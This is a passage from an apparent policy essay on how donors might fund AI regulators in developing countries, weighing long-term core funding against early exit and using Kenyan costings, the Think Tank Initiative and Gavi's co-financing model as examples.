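According to the Emirates Foundation white paper, most grants last one to three years, while institutions take a decade to build. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), which reports the claim, gives no data for either number. Both are plausible, since the Gates Foundation's AI commitment lasts two years and Tanzania's medicines regulator needed fifteen years to reach the level WHO considers stable.

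The main argument for long-term core funding, which pays an institution's general running costs, is that it helps with staffing. A specialist is more likely to leave a bank for a ten-year post than for an 18-month project, and a regulator whose salaries are secure can start cases that take years. From 2008 to 2019, the Think Tank Initiative, funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre and others, gave core funding to 43 think tanks in 20 countries. The external evaluation found that the money helped them hire senior staff and set their own research agendas, but that many still had trouble replacing it.

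The argument for donors leaving early is that a finance ministry has no reason to pay for something a donor already covers. Chunling Lu and colleagues (2010), in *The Lancet*, estimated that governments cut their own health spending by $0.43 to $1.14 for each dollar of health aid they received. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid (2012) reworked the data and found that the result depended on a few unusual observations, so the effect may be much smaller. Kenya's government increased the Kenyan office's budget without a donor paying the salaries, which adds a little support for early exit, but Kenya is richer than many countries that need an AI regulator.

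Long-term donor funding also gives a regulator some protection from its own government, because the regulator can investigate a ministry without risking next month's salaries. However, a minister can then call the regulator a foreign project, and the donor may be no more reliable than the treasury. In March 2025 the American government cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes of its aid agency, USAID, within weeks of starting a review.

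Funders can set the length of a grant separately from the share of costs it covers, and they could offer much longer grants. The donor's KSh 180 million in the example would pay 60 per cent of the unit's costs for five years or 30 per cent for ten. The ten-year option would require Kenya to find KSh 42 million in the first year. If the government refused, the donor would at least learn early on that it didn't want the unit enough to keep it. The donor's 30 per cent should go to things the unit can do without for a few months, such as new test questions, and the national budget should cover salaries from the start.

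Lesotho could not pass that test, and a donor that applied it everywhere would exclude the poorest countries. Gavi handles a similar problem by asking governments to pay a rising share of vaccine costs as national income grows, with several years' notice before its support ends. A funder could do the same for regulators, covering nearly all the costs in the poorest countries and ending its support based on national income instead of a project's end date. It could also set aside a year's salaries, KSh 30 million in the Kenyan example, for the regulator to use if the government missed a payment. The money would have to be held in a trust outside the regulator's accounts, or the Treasury might claim it as surplus.
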